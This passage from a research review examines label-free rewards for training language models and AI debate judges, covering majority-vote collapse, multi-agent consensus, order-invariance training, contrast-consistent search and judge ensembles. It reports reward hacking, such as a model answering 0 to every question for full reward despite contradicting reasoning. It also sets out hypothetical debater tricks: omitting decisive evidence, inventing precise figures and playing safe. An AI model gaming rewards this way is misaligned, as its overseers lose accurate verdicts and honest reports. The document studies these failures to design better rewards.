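He et al. turned the collapse into a diagnostic called the Model Collapse Step. This is the training step at which reward accuracy, or how often the vote gives the same reward as the true answer would, drops below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. In the fastest version, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the diagnostic used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

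The paper describes the diagnostic as needing no true answers, but defines it in terms of reward accuracy, which nobody can compute without them. A team working on the congestion charge has no such answers, so it could not use the diagnostic.

### The model that answered zero

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it had learned to secure agreement by giving the same final answer to every question.

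One question was how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength from 100 grams of water. The model calculated that this required 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. Another question was how to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque and slowed by friction. The model derived the correct formula, but again answered 0. It received the full reward both times because all its samples gave the same answer.

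Anyone who read the reasoning would have noticed that it didn't match the final answer. Rahman and colleagues define reasoning faithfulness as the share of responses whose reasoning supports the final answer. They found that models with more faithful reasoning generally did better when the reward was unreliable. Only models that already specialised in mathematics benefited from majority voting without further preparation.

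Whether votes help depends heavily on what the model can do before training starts to reward agreement. Llama 3.2 3B started to benefit from votes after the researchers fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning, but not after they fine-tuned it on the same problems with only the final solutions. Additional training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text strengthened the benefit but could not replace the reasoning examples.

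### Training on the consensus of collaborative debates

The best results for consensus come from Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), presented in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Three copies of one model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The majority answer after this second round becomes the label.

The argument for MACA is that an answer that survives debate is better supported than one that merely recurs in separate samples. The researchers compared training the model to imitate the majority's responses, rewarding it for giving the majority's answer, and training it to prefer the majority's whole chain of reasoning to the minority's. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,500 training questions and 500 test questions from each dataset. The table gives the results for Llama 8B on MATH,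 a set of competition problems.

| Training on the consensus | Accuracy of the three copies' final vote | Accuracy of one copy alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 22.9% |
| Imitation | 34.1% | 23.2% |
| Majority-vote reward | 45.9% | 29.7% |
| Preference for the majority's reasoning | 59.7% | 46.0% |

The gains were uneven. For Phi 4B, the best method raised the accuracy of a single copy on the same problems by only 2.8 points. For Llama 3B on school arithmetic, the majority-vote reward lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 52.4%. Some improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data, with gains of up to 16.3 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. During training the models could write only 256 tokens per response, so part of the gain might have come from learning to finish within the limit. Improvements persisted when the researchers removed it.

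*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* warns that majorities can be wrong, since combining poor reasoning can compound errors instead of cancelling them, especially in small models. MACA limits the damage by computing the consensus before training and keeping it fixed, so a model that answers 0 to everything gets no reward unless the consensus was already 0. In the experiments of He and colleagues, by contrast, the model's new answers set the next label.

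The framework also allows repeated rounds, in which the trained copies debate again to produce new labels. This would let the model influence its own training target, though less often than if the labels changed at every step. Accuracy gains from a fixed set of labels don't show what many rounds would do.

### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where almost every majority vote was wrong, and its scores on other problems improved. The sharpening theorem does not easily explain how wrong labels could help, because it treats each question separately.

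Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training sums the changes from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one set of parameters. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. The effect of errors therefore depends on whether they add up across questions.

Suppose 64 questions have wrong labels, and each error pushes the parameters by the same amount. If the directions are unrelated, the combined push is about eight times (√64) as large as a single one, compared with 64 times if they all point the same way. The useful part of the signal shares a direction across questions, so in a large batch it outgrows the unrelated errors.

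Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same responses with different rewards. They measured the cosine of the angle between the change each reward would produce and the change that scoring against the true answers would produce. A cosine of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Estimated cosine with the true-answer update |
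|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, flipped by a rule about length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, flipped by the same rule more often | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The rule rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest incorrect ones. It did far more harm than random flips at the same error rate, because all its errors favoured short answers. The estimate above 1 is due to sampling error. A reward model trained on preferences reached 0.98, slightly but measurably short of the true direction, because it favoured certain kinds of response on every question.

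Training on some questions also helped the model on others. In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. Of 134 hard problems that the model never trained on, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 had a correct one.

This account may also explain why Yue and Vance's majority vote did little harm while their jury of five judges erased a category. The vote's errors were scattered, but the judges repeatedly doubted the same kind of answer.

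Training on true answers still gave better results. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. The training runs were short, and Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions, where errors on different questions would be biased in the same direction.

### How chance picks the winner

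The theorem's assumption of a stable leader can fail when two answers start almost level. If a judge favours the congestion charge by 55% to 45%, the charge loses a majority vote of five independent runs 41% of the time. If training then rewards the verdict against the charge, the charge starts the next vote with a smaller lead or none. At 80% to 20%, the charge loses only 6% of the time.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out how such races end. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with probability

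P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Z > initial gap / accumulated noise)

Z is a standard normal variable, and the gap is the difference between the two leading answers' initial scores. The noise comes from the random votes and grows with the square root of the step size, so smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong.

A network's answers share parameters, so an update that makes an unpopular answer less likely can also make a leading answer less likely. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and used them to predict which answer would win. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions with ten options, which resemble verdicts more than long calculations do. The method used no outcome data, but it predicted the winner better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

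They counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95%. In the runs continued to 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its answer afterwards. They also discuss an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which similarly found that the right answer persists for a while as a minority before a wrong majority becomes almost irreversible.

For one of the models, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of 500 questions. It would have helped if the runner-up had overtaken the leader on those questions, but the vote can't be used to identify them. The predictions can be used to identify questions whose outcome is still open, and Hwang and colleagues suggest using labels or extra exploration on those. On a contested policy question, developers could at least repeat the training to learn whether the final verdict depended on chance.

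### How one answer spreads across questions

A race within each question doesn't explain why a model would answer 0 to every question. The number of questions may help explain it. The model remained stable when He and colleagues trained it for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but it collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding explains this with parameters that affect every question, such as a general preference for one answer. With N questions, the parameters specific to each question receive only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared ones collect the signal from all N. A small shared preference grows as long as most questions are undecided, which for votes of three samples means that the leading answer has less than about 79%. Adding questions slows the individual decisions and gives the shared preference more time to take over. In a simple model, collapse begins at about

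N = ln(1/δ) / (c² × G)

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, c is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling c cuts the safe number of questions to roughly a quarter. In simulations with c = 0.1 and every question starting at 62% to 38%, the threshold was 536 questions.

Ding then trained a small network to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version designed without the shared direction never collapsed, but it did once Ding put a shared direction back. Predictions based on the initial network matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, and they usually underestimated the risk of collapse. One confident network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

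An obvious fix is to reward the model for balancing its answers across a batch. This stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It split its answers evenly according to some pattern unrelated to the task. For the same reason, an even split between verdicts for and against policy proposals would not show that the verdicts were sound.

Ding's explanation seems to conflict with that of Wilson and colleagues, who recommend fresh and varied questions. Training length may explain the difference. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted about 20 steps, during which errors mostly cancelled. Even so, the errors from different steps pointed slightly in the same direction (an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true-answer updates) and accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict. A longer run might amplify this shared part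 of the errors in the way Ding describes, though nobody has followed one run through both stages.

### From mathematics to contested verdicts

None of these experiments trained opposed debaters on the consistency of a judge's verdicts. Debate also differs from them because developers usually keep the judge's parameters fixed, so the judge cannot learn to be more certain and the debaters can only make it more certain through their speeches. Keeping the judge fixed is a limited safeguard, since Kenton and colleagues' single-player baseline led a fixed judge to accept more and more wrong solutions.

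The majority is also less likely to be right when there are only two possible verdicts. If a model solves a mathematics problem 40% of the time and spreads its errors over ten wrong answers, at 6% each, the right answer wins the vote. But if a judge choosing between two debaters is right 40% of the time, the other 60% of its verdicts all go to the wrong debater, who wins the majority.

The majority verdict on the congestion charge may reflect only the model's initial leaning. Running the judge 50 times produces 50 verdicts from that same leaning. If it gives too little weight to people like the hospital cleaner, it will do so again in debates about parking fees or bus routes. Because these errors all lean the same way, adding more policy questions would reinforce them instead of cancelling them out.

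A general preference for the status quo, which may have swayed the jury in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, would have the same effect. Training on consistency could teach debaters to appeal to it in every debate, and the verdicts would become more uniform even if the arguments were no better.

Rewards based on checking an answer have held up better than rewards based on repetition. He and colleagues trained models to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and had the models check their own expressions. The models tried to exploit the checker at first, but the accuracy of the reward recovered and performance kept improving. Such expressions are hard to find but easy to check. In the congestion charge debate, a judge could similarly check the traffic forecast, but not how much the cleaner's costs should count.

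For that part of the question, an uncertain verdict may be the most accurate one available. Suppose the judge favours the charge in 60 of 100 runs because the considerations are closely balanced. Its consistency is 0.52, and a city council can see that the decision is a close call. If training makes the judge favour the charge in 97 runs, consistency rises to 0.94. The recommendation and the evidence are unchanged, but the council can no longer tell that the decision is close.

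## Rewarding verdicts that do not change when sides or wording are swapped

Repeating a judgment can't reveal a bias that affects every run in the same way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges across about 541,000 judgments. When Qwen 3 8B compared the same two responses again, it almost always gave the same verdict, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias of the 21, with the first response's share of wins 19 percentage points from an even split.

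Swapping the order exposes this bias, so developers could reward debaters for verdicts that stay the same after the swap. Debaters can earn that reward by presenting stronger evidence, but also by making arguments too empty to influence the judge.

### Four kinds of swap

In a debate on the congestion charge, researchers can swap four things.

| What changes | Error it should reveal | How debaters can pass without better arguments |
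|---|---|---|
| Order: the charge's opponent speaks first instead of second | The judge favours the first or last speaker | Both speak so vaguely that the judge keeps the opinion it already had |
| Sides: the debater who defended the charge now attacks it | The judge favours one debater's style | Both adopt the same style and leave the judge to its prior opinion |
| Strength: a stronger or weaker model takes over one side | The judge rewards skill instead of the better answer | The stronger debater holds back its best objections |
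| Wording: someone rephrases the question or the speeches | The judge reacts to particular phrases | Both rely on a claim that misleads the judge in any wording |

Researchers have to vary speaking order and sides separately. If the debater arguing for the charge always speaks first, a judge who always sides with the first speaker will pass the side-swap test by giving the same verdict both times. Swapping sides is also a weak test when one model plays both debaters, because they argue with the same skill and style.

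Debater strength is the hardest of the four to treat as irrelevant, because a stronger opponent may be the only one to notice that the traffic forecast leaves out a new metro line. The verdict should then change, but a reward for invariance would penalise the correction.

An AI judge's verdict can depend on how its instructions are worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models a second set of judging instructions with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the tested cases. One model also favoured the first response on 21 of 29 tasks. The study was small and covered only one company's models.

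### How an empty debate raises invariance

A simple model shows why vague speeches help. Let u be the judge's opinion before the debate, e the net effect of the evidence, and b its bias towards the first speaker. Positive values of u and e favour the charge. The judge's leaning is

u + e + b when the charge's advocate speaks first

u + e − b when the advocate speaks second

The verdict is the same in both orders if u + e is further from zero than b. Suppose u = 1 and b = 0.5, and the opponent's point about the metro line contributes e = −1. Then u + e = 0, so the judge sides with whoever speaks first, and the debate fails the test. If the opponent never mentions the metro line, u + e = 1 and the charge wins in both orders. The debate then passes, but the judge never hears the only evidence against its original opinion.

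The opponent could also pass by finding twice as much evidence, which would make the sum −1. But leaving a point out is easier than finding another one as strong. The judge's order bias stays at 0.5 in every case, and developers would have to train the judge to reduce it.

### Why any fixed set of verdicts passes

A judge who ignores the debate and reads each verdict from a fixed list gets a perfect invariance score of 1. For ten questions with two possible verdicts each, there are 1,024 such lists (2¹⁰), and they all get the same score. If the questions have right answers, only one of these lists is right on all ten. A list with nine right verdicts scores the same as the list with the opposite verdict on every question, which has only one right. Invariance can therefore be used to rule out judges that react to irrelevant changes, but not to rank the remaining judges by accuracy.

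Norman and colleagues' data contain a real example. They compared verdicts with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of only 1.3 percentage points, but its kappa on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons judged by human experts, was the lowest of the 21 models at 0.376. GPT-5.4 had over six times as much position bias but a higher kappa, 0.457. The bias figure is an average, so flips in opposite directions can cancel out, and a low value does not guarantee that few verdicts change.

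The argument about lists shows which lists could get a perfect score, but not which one training would find. A model that already knows many right answers might tend towards a good list. Researchers have tested this idea in a related setting, where they try to extract a model's knowledge without labels.

### The theorem against contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a model's knowledge through logical consistency. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It records the model's internal activations for both copies and adjusts them so that the added word alone no longer separates the two groups. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations into a probability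 that the statement is true. The probe sees no labels and learns by minimising

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes the probe for giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Across five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The loss doesn't determine which side of a probe means "Yes", so the researchers used labels to choose the more accurate reading in their evaluation.

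Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the conditions fit any set of answers. Let h be a rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and let the probe give p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss for any h, including one that matches the truth, one that matches its opposite, and one that depends only on whether the question contains an even number of letters.

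Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any trained probe and any desired set of answers, the proof replaces p(yes) with 1 − p(yes) and p(no) with 1 − p(no) wherever the two disagree. This reverses the probe's answer but leaves the first term unchanged, because that term depends only on how far p(yes) + p(no) is from one. With the symmetrical version of the second term that Farquhar and colleagues used, the whole loss stays the same.

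This is the argument about lists in mathematical form. Like that argument, it proves that arbitrary solutions exist. Farquhar and colleagues note that it doesn't prove that training finds them or that a simple probe can represent them.

### What the probes found instead of knowledge

Their experiments show that training can find the wrong feature. In one test, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were meant to detect whether each review was positive, but their accuracy on that task fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word with perfect accuracy.

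In a more realistic test, the prompt stated the opinion of an invented expert called Alice. The probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though they may only have detected whether her stated opinion matched the added label. A subtler version gave only examples of her answers about other texts, which were correct except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while classifying other topics well. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly avoided this mistake.

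Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with a standard method that looks for the main direction of variation in the activations and ignores consistency. The two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. This suggests that the consistency conditions contributed little and that both methods found whatever feature was most prominent.

In a debate on public policy, the most prominent feature could be which political party usually supports the proposal. A judge that based its verdict on that feature would give the same verdict whenever the sides or wording were swapped.

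### When consistency does recover the truth

The strongest reply to this pessimism comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a whole dataset at once by searching for labels with a high score on

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. Predictability alone would favour giving every example the same label. The penalty for contradictions blocks this, for instance by penalising the model for labelling two different answers to the same sum as true.

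The method performed as well as training on true labels in two tasks, checking school arithmetic and spotting common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues also tested it on identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, and it was right 80% of the time. The human labels were fully consistent with one another but only 60% accurate.

The method works when the model already has a strong idea of what the researchers want. In a test designed to make it fail, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way of knowing this preference, and the method did no better than chance. On the congestion charge, it might similarly find a coherent standard that differs from the city residents' own.

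Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used several methods, including CCS, which is related to the method of Wen and colleagues but needs less compute. In one dataset, each political statement had two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Most methods did well when the task was to classify statements by leaning and poorly when it was to classify them by accuracy, because they sorted the statements by leaning in both cases.

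Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on a dataset that mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with claims about what society ought to do. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and give the political claims middling scores. None of the methods did this reliably. Combining several predictors, or adding training on easy labelled questions, helped only partly. The models were small open ones, so stronger models might do better, but a debate on the congestion charge contains the same mixture of fact and value.

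### Training judges to ignore order

Attempts to train on order invariance have so far focused on judges instead of debaters. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to decide which of two responses was better. The judge received a consistency reward of 1 only if it chose the better response in both orders, so the reward required labels, which the researchers obtained without human raters. For mathematics, they paired right and wrong solutions. For ordinary requests, they had a model answer a distorted version of the request and used that answer as the worse response.

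In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on pairs of right and wrong answers to reasoning problems. For each pair, the judge produced 16 judgments with the answers in one order and 16 with the order swapped. Each correct judgment earned a reward. Training compared each reward with the average for its own order and with the average across both orders, which taught the judge to treat the two orders as one problem.

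Both teams reported how often the judge was right in both orders and how often its verdict changed. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures. The average counts a changed verdict or a tie as half right.

| Judge and benchmark | Right in both orders | Verdict changed, or tie | Remaining pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B, trained on both orders (PPE Correctness) | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 57.5% |
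| J1 8B, consistency reward (PPE Correctness) | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% |
| J1 8B, scoring responses separately (PPE Correctness) | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |
| J4R 7B, before training (JudgeBench) | 49.1% | 31.1% | 19.7% | 64.7% |
| J4R 7B, after training (JudgeBench) | 56.9% | 18.9% | 24.3% | 66.3% |

The remaining pairs, where the verdict neither changed nor was right in both orders, are mostly ones the judge got wrong both times. In each comparison, this group grew along with the group of correct verdicts. The consistency reward in J1 reduced changed verdicts by 8.1 points, while pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points and the remaining pairs by 3.3. Whitehouse and colleagues also measured accuracy in a single order, which fell slightly from 59.2% to 58.4%.

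The third row shows most clearly that a judge can become invariant to order without becoming noticeably better at telling good responses from bad ones. This judge scores each response without seeing the other, so order cannot affect its scores. It can still give both responses the same score, which happened on 9.4% of pairs. Its average accuracy was almost the same as that of the judge trained with the consistency reward.

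J4R improved by about 1.6 points on average. Labels contributed to this, since ordinary training on the same labelled pairs also raised the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders, from 49.1% to 52.0%. When Xu and colleagues used only the comparison across both orders, without the one within each order, the judge hardly changed. Training on reasoning problems also lowered the judge's scores on two tasks closer to value questions, from 83.3% to 77.8% for judging helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% for judging long answers to open-ended questions. A weaker starting model improved on both.

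*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses another kind of invariance. A judge may score one response higher than another when it reads them separately, but prefer the other in a direct comparison. Training raised the consistency between the two kinds of judgment from 60.6% to 65.5%, and agreement with human annotators on one test set from 69.6% to 76.8%. Despite its name, the consistency reward compares each verdict with reference scores rather than with the judge's other verdicts, and a tie earns the reward only when the reference scores are equal.

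All three experiments therefore rewarded correct verdicts, with consistency as a by-product or an extra condition. They show that invariance can accompany better judging when labels determine which verdicts are rewarded. A team working on the congestion charge would have to train without labels, and a judge that always sided against new charges would then get as much reward as a careful one.

### Rewarding answers that survive rewording

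In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invariance without labels. They reworded each mathematics problem, for example by changing the story around it, and had the model answer both versions several times. They then treated the most common answer to each version as the correct answer to the other. A second variant took the majority answer from a slowly changing copy of the model, so that the model being trained had less influence on its own target.

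The table gives results for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Majority vote on the reworded problem | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |

Rewording improved results on three of the four sets and slightly worsened them on AIME, the hardest. Zhang and colleagues also report steadier training, without the collapse that ended many runs trained on plain majority votes. The model can now earn a reward for a mistake caused by one phrase only if the mistake appears in both versions.

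Rewording still can't rule out errors that don't depend on the phrasing. A model that answers 0 to every problem, original or reworded, receives full marks. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their method makes such solutions harder to reach. Rewording also wouldn't change a model's opinion on the congestion charge or the tendency towards certainty that the sharpening theorem describes.

### Requiring the verdict to respond to evidence

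A fixed list of verdicts fails once researchers also require responsiveness. They can compare a copy of the debate without its decisive evidence with a copy that lacks only rhetoric, such as confident phrases and appeals to the judge. A simple score is

responsiveness score = P(verdict changes without the evidence) − P(verdict changes without the rhetoric)

The subtraction removes the credit that an erratic judge would get for changing its mind at random. These figures are invented.

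| Judge | Changes without the evidence | Changes without the rhetoric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed list | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Follows the more confident speaker | 10% | 60% | −0.5 |
| Weighs sound evidence | 80% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Believes exact figures, real or invented | 80% | 10% | 0.7 |

The score separates the first three judges from the fourth, which invariance alone cannot do. It also flags the debate where the opponent kept quiet about the metro line, because that debate contains no evidence whose removal would matter. But the score shows only that the evidence influenced the judge, so it does not separate the last two judges.

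A sound verdict may also stay the same when a sound argument is removed. If figures from two cities each show that a charge reduces traffic, deleting one set should not change the verdict. Researchers can partly account for this by also measuring the judge's confidence. A fall from 90% to 70% shows that the deleted figures mattered, even though the verdict stayed the same.

No published experiment appears to have rewarded debaters for this combination, so the case for it is theoretical. The combination is still more promising than rewarding invariance alone, because debaters can no longer earn the full reward by saying nothing.

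### Who decides which evidence is decisive

Researchers can find the decisive step in a mathematics problem by checking the solution, but the congestion charge debate has no solution to check, so someone has to choose what to delete. If the judge chooses, the test is circular, because whatever sways the judge counts as decisive. If the debaters choose, they can mark the passages they have learned will sway the judge.

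An outside reviewer can do better on questions of fact. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a record of reasoning in which each claim has a type and must meet the standard of evidence for that type. A debater who claims that the charge reduced traffic would have to rule out other causes, such as the metro line. A reviewer could write down this requirement before the debate and later delete the passage that meets it. Chang and Chang have not yet tested their design in practice.

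The hospital cleaner's story is harder to classify. One reviewer may treat it as evidence of what the charge would do to shift workers, while another may call it rhetoric because it is a vivid story about one person. Only the first reviewer expects the verdict to change when the story is removed, so a judge that passes one reviewer's test fails the other's. Whoever decides whether the story is evidence or rhetoric also decides how much shift workers count, and training would pass that decision on to the debaters.

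Developers could have reviewers with different values classify the passages, then delete only those that all the reviewers classify alike. This would work for the traffic forecast. But the test would leave out the passage about the cleaner, and debaters would learn that they get no reward for talking about such people.

Debaters could also game the parts that reviewers agree on. A debater might rest its case on one fact and leave out supporting evidence, so that deleting the fact is certain to change the verdict. It might repeatedly refer to "the figures above", so that the judge reacts to the obvious gap when they are removed. Or it might invent a precise forecast, such as 18.4%, which would count as decisive if the reviewer didn't check it. In the other half of the test, it could make its rhetoric so dull that removing it wouldn't affect the verdict.

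Replacing evidence works better than deleting it because it leaves no gap in the text. A reviewer could change the forecast from 18.4% to 3% and keep the rest of the speech the same, which should make the judge less favourable to the charge. Reviewers could also choose the passage after the debate, so that debaters can't prepare for a particular change. An invented forecast would still pass this test, because a judge who believes 18.4% will probably believe 3% too.

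## Whether combining several measures resists gaming

Each label-free measure has its own weakness, so developers might combine several, hoping that no trick works on all of them. Suppose they test two pairs of debaters on 100 questions whose answers they know but don't use for scoring. One pair argues from the evidence. In the other pair, one debater always defends the popular answer in cautious terms, and its opponent hardly objects.

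| Pair | Agreement | Consistency | Invariance | Mean | Minimum | Product | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the evidence | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 75 |
| Plays safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 55 |

The pair that plays safe scores higher on all three measures, so it also scores higher on their mean, minimum and product, and on any other formula that rises with each measure, whatever its weights. Developers could also penalise differences between the measures, to catch debaters who have gamed only one of them. That would slightly widen the safe pair's lead, because its three scores are identical and it would avoid the penalty.

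### When gaming one measure costs score on another

A combination helps when a trick that raises one measure lowers another by enough to cancel the gain. If a trick changes the measures by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, a weighted sum changes by

change in reward = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

and the trick pays only if the total is positive.

Invariance and responsiveness conflict. Suppose the debater opposing the charge doesn't mention the metro line, which raises invariance from 0.8 to 1 but cuts responsiveness from 0.7 to 0. If responsiveness has weight w and invariance has weight 1 − w, silence changes the reward by 0.2(1 − w) − 0.7w. The change is negative once w exceeds about 0.22, so a fairly small weight on responsiveness is enough to keep the objection in the debate.

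Adding responsiveness also changes the ranking of the two pairs. A third pair in the table wins by inventing exact figures that every judge believes, and it also scores 1.0 on agreement, consistency and invariance.

| Pair | Responsiveness | Mean of four measures | Minimum | Product | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the evidence | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 75 |
| Plays safe | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
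| Invents exact figures | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50 |

The pair that argues the evidence now scores higher than the pair that plays safe, though only slightly higher on the mean. But the pair that invents figures, which has the fewest correct verdicts of all, ties with the pair that argues the evidence on the minimum and beats it on the mean and the product.

Rewarding judge agreement conflicts with rewarding wins only some of the time. A debater that softens its case against a determined opponent loses votes, so in the earlier payoff example the win reward kept the debaters arguing until the weight on agreement passed 0.6. But a false claim that all the judges believe raises both votes and agreement.

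Agreement and consistency hardly conflict. If every judge independently favours the charge with the same probability p, the chance that two judges match is p² + (1 − p)². The chance that one judge gives the same verdict twice is also p² + (1 − p)², so a developer who rewards both measures is then counting the same thing twice.

A trick that raises one measure can also leave the others unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed the judge's test rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. An equal-weight average of the two figures would have risen by 28 points. The minimum of the two would have resisted the trick better, because it could never have exceeded the precision.

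### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what a panel's scores can tell a developer about its errors. In the simplest version of their model, each judge gives a draft

score = quality + offset + shared error + own error

The offset is the same for every draft answering a question, so it can't change which draft wins. The shared error varies from draft to draft but is the same for every judge. Each judge's own error is independent of the others'. For a panel of J judges with equal offsets,

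error variance of the average score = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their average. This measure leaves out the shared variance, which adding judges doesn't reduce. Two invented panels of five judges show how misleading the measure can be.

| Panel | Shared variance | Own variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
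|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with a common blind spot | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Judges with separate quirks | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The judges with separate quirks disagree ten times as much, but their average has a fifth of the error variance. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would pick the worse one.

A better statistic wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose all five judges give three drafts the scores 8, 6 and 4. Those may be the drafts' true qualities, or the true qualities may be 4, 6 and 8 and the judges may share errors of +4, 0 and −4. The scores are identical in both cases, so anything a developer calculates from them is identical too. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that one can add any pattern with an average of zero to the drafts' qualities and subtract it from the shared errors without changing any score. To tell the cases apart, developers need evidence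 from outside the panel or an assumption about how the judges err.

A stronger judge could supply the outside evidence, but its random errors can't be told apart from an error that the whole panel shares. Two outside standards with unrelated errors would remove this distortion. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned standards from different model families, their rankings correlated at 0.42 on school arithmetic and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The congestion charge question is closer to the open-ended prompts, where the two standards tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

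### How much selection inflates the winning score

A developer who draws K drafts and keeps the one with the highest average score will tend to keep one that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab limit the size of this effect. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, then

expected overstatement ≤ average offset + √(2v log K)

The proof rests on the fact that the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive number λ, the expected largest error is at most

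(log K) / λ + λv / 2

and choosing the λ that makes this smallest gives the square root. The winner's quality also falls short of the best draft's by at most 2√(2v log K) on average, because the shortfall can't exceed the gap between the largest error and the smallest.

With v = 1, the square root is 2.9 for 64 drafts and 4.1 for 4,096, so squaring the number of drafts raises the limit by only 41%. A panel lowers the limit by reducing v, but it reduces v less when the judges share errors. Nine judges with independent errors would cut the square root to 33% of its value for a single judge. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which left nine judges worth about two effective votes. At that correlation, nine judges would cut the square root only to 68%.

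The formula is more reassuring for best-of-n selection than for training. If one rare argument completely fools the panel, a v estimated from ordinary drafts will be too small. The result covers drafts that respond to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved after every response. Training on the judges' scores pushes the policy towards the judges' errors, and Afrin and Shihab say this condition can fail when policies and judges evolve together.

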